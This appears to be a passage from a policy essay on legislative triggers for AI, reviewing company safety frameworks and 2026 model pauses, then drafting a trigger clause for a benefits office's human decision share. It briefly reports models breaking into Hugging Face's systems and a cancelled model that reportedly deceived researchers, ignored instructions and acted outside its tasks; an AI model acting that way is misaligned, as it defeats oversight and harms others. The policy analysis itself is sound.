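Instead of waiting for a shock, a legislature can set a trigger in advance. A trigger is a measurable condition that starts a stated policy response. AI companies have tried this on themselves since 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks. Both promised to test models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model that crossed a threshold until they had suitable safeguards. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

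Both companies later loosened their promises:

- In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category, although that was one of the few with a direct bearing on whether people keep their own judgement.
- In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released the first model to which it applied the standard.
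- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge on training.

Some of these changes may have been sensible, since the companies wrote the first versions with little idea of what the tests would find. The timing is harder to defend, because a threshold gives little protection if the company can change the rule just as a model reaches it.

In the summer of 2026, some of the triggers worked. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Earlier models had reached only the "High" level (MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026)). OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold.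 It released Astra less than four weeks later (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The framework permits this if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI itself decided that they were.

Another pause followed an actual accident. OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then stopped training new models for two weeks to improve its internal safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known about the breach until a week after it happened, so no trigger could have worked sooner. Competition also limits what one company's pause can achieve. When OpenAI paused some model work in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its safeguards made slowing down unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the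 public.

The most expensive decision came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. By then OpenAI also had an alignment test that could block a model before OpenAI's own staff used it.

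This is evidence that a company will give up a product after a bad test result, even while its rivals keep going. It is weaker evidence for fixed triggers, because OpenAI both set "the bar" and judged whether it was met. Like the tests that Amodei wants governments to require, these tests don't measure how much work people hand over to a model.

### A sample trigger clause

A public trigger for the benefits office could treat doubt the way OpenAI does, but with someone outside the office taking the measurement, setting the threshold and deciding the response. The figures below are illustrative and assume that people decided 90% of claims before the office introduced its first AI system.

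| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of disability claims that a caseworker decided after examining the evidence. The public auditor estimates it every quarter from 400 random claims and lowers the estimate if caseworkers miss planted errors. |
| Baseline | 90%, the average for the two years before the first AI system. Only the legislature may change it. |
| Threshold | Each quarter the auditor takes the shortfall from 90, subtracts 1 for harmless variation and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. The auditor opens an inquiry when the total passes 8. The response begins if the share is below 80% for two quarters in a row, or below 70% in any one. If the office can't supply the records, the response begins anyway. |
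| Immediate response | The office may not hand any further decisions to software. |
| Deadline | The legislature has 90 days to vote on whether to accept the lower share. |
| Default action | If the legislature doesn't vote, the office must bring the share back to 85% within 12 months. |
| Appeal | The office, its supplier, the union or any claimant may ask a court within 30 days to check the auditor's finding, including a finding that nothing is wrong. The freeze stays in place until the court rules. |

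If the share fell by one point a quarter, the running total would reach 10 in quarter 5 and trigger the inquiry. The freeze would follow in quarter 12, leaving the office seven quarters to change course. A single update that moved most claims to software would trigger the freeze after one quarter.

The default action matters most because it brings people back if legislators do nothing. Like an expiry date, it puts the burden on those who want to keep the automation. Legislators who prefer the software would have to vote in public to keep it, and they may have good reasons to do so.

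The default is realistic only if the clause takes effect early. An office that needs 400 caseworkers to decide every claim would have to find about 28 more to raise the share of claims they decide from 78% to 85%. It would need 260 more to raise that share from 20% to 85%.

In the United States, the auditor could not order the freeze. A 1985 law required automatic spending cuts whenever the federal deficit exceeded a yearly target, and had the head of Congress's audit office determine the cuts. The Supreme Court struck down that role in 1986 because Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove. An American version of the clause would have the auditor report the figure and would require an executive official to act on it.

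### How the clause could fail

Managers could keep up the share of decisions made by people while handing the decisions that matter to software. Suppose the office handles 80,000 routine renewals and 20,000 new claims a year. If people decide all the renewals and software decides all the new claims, the share is exactly 80%, and the freeze never starts. The auditor should therefore publish separate figures for new claims and for refusals, with a threshold for each. The office could also stop counting some refusals as decisions, for example by returning applications as "incomplete". To catch this, the auditor would have to sample from everything that claimants send in, including applications that were never recorded as claims.

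A threshold can also become a target. A manager might legally automate down to 81% and stop there. The inquiry would at least make this public, because the running total grows while the shortfall lasts.

Legislatures can undo their own triggers. The 1985 deficit law was supposed to balance the budget by 1991. When the automatic cuts threatened to become painful, Congress postponed the goal to 1993, and in 1990 it replaced the whole scheme. No ordinary law can stop a later legislature from doing the same to the benefits clause. The clause can only make legislators do it openly, which doesn't happen when a manager renews a software contract. A government could also cut the auditor's budget until it couldn't pay for sampling. Missing records from the office start the response, so a missing report from the auditor should start it too.

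The clause could also take effect when nothing is wrong. In a recession, claims might double within months, and the office might let software settle the simplest ones so that people could pay their rent. The share of claims decided by people would then fall sharply, even if caseworkers decided as many as before. A minister should be able to suspend the freeze for up to six months by publishing the reason, but only once every three years, because otherwise ministers could use any backlog to justify a suspension.

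Finally, the software might make fewer mistakes than caseworkers on some kinds of claims. The default action would then give those claimants worse decisions to keep people in practice. The auditor's report should estimate how much worse, so that legislators know what they are choosing when they vote or let the 90 days run out.
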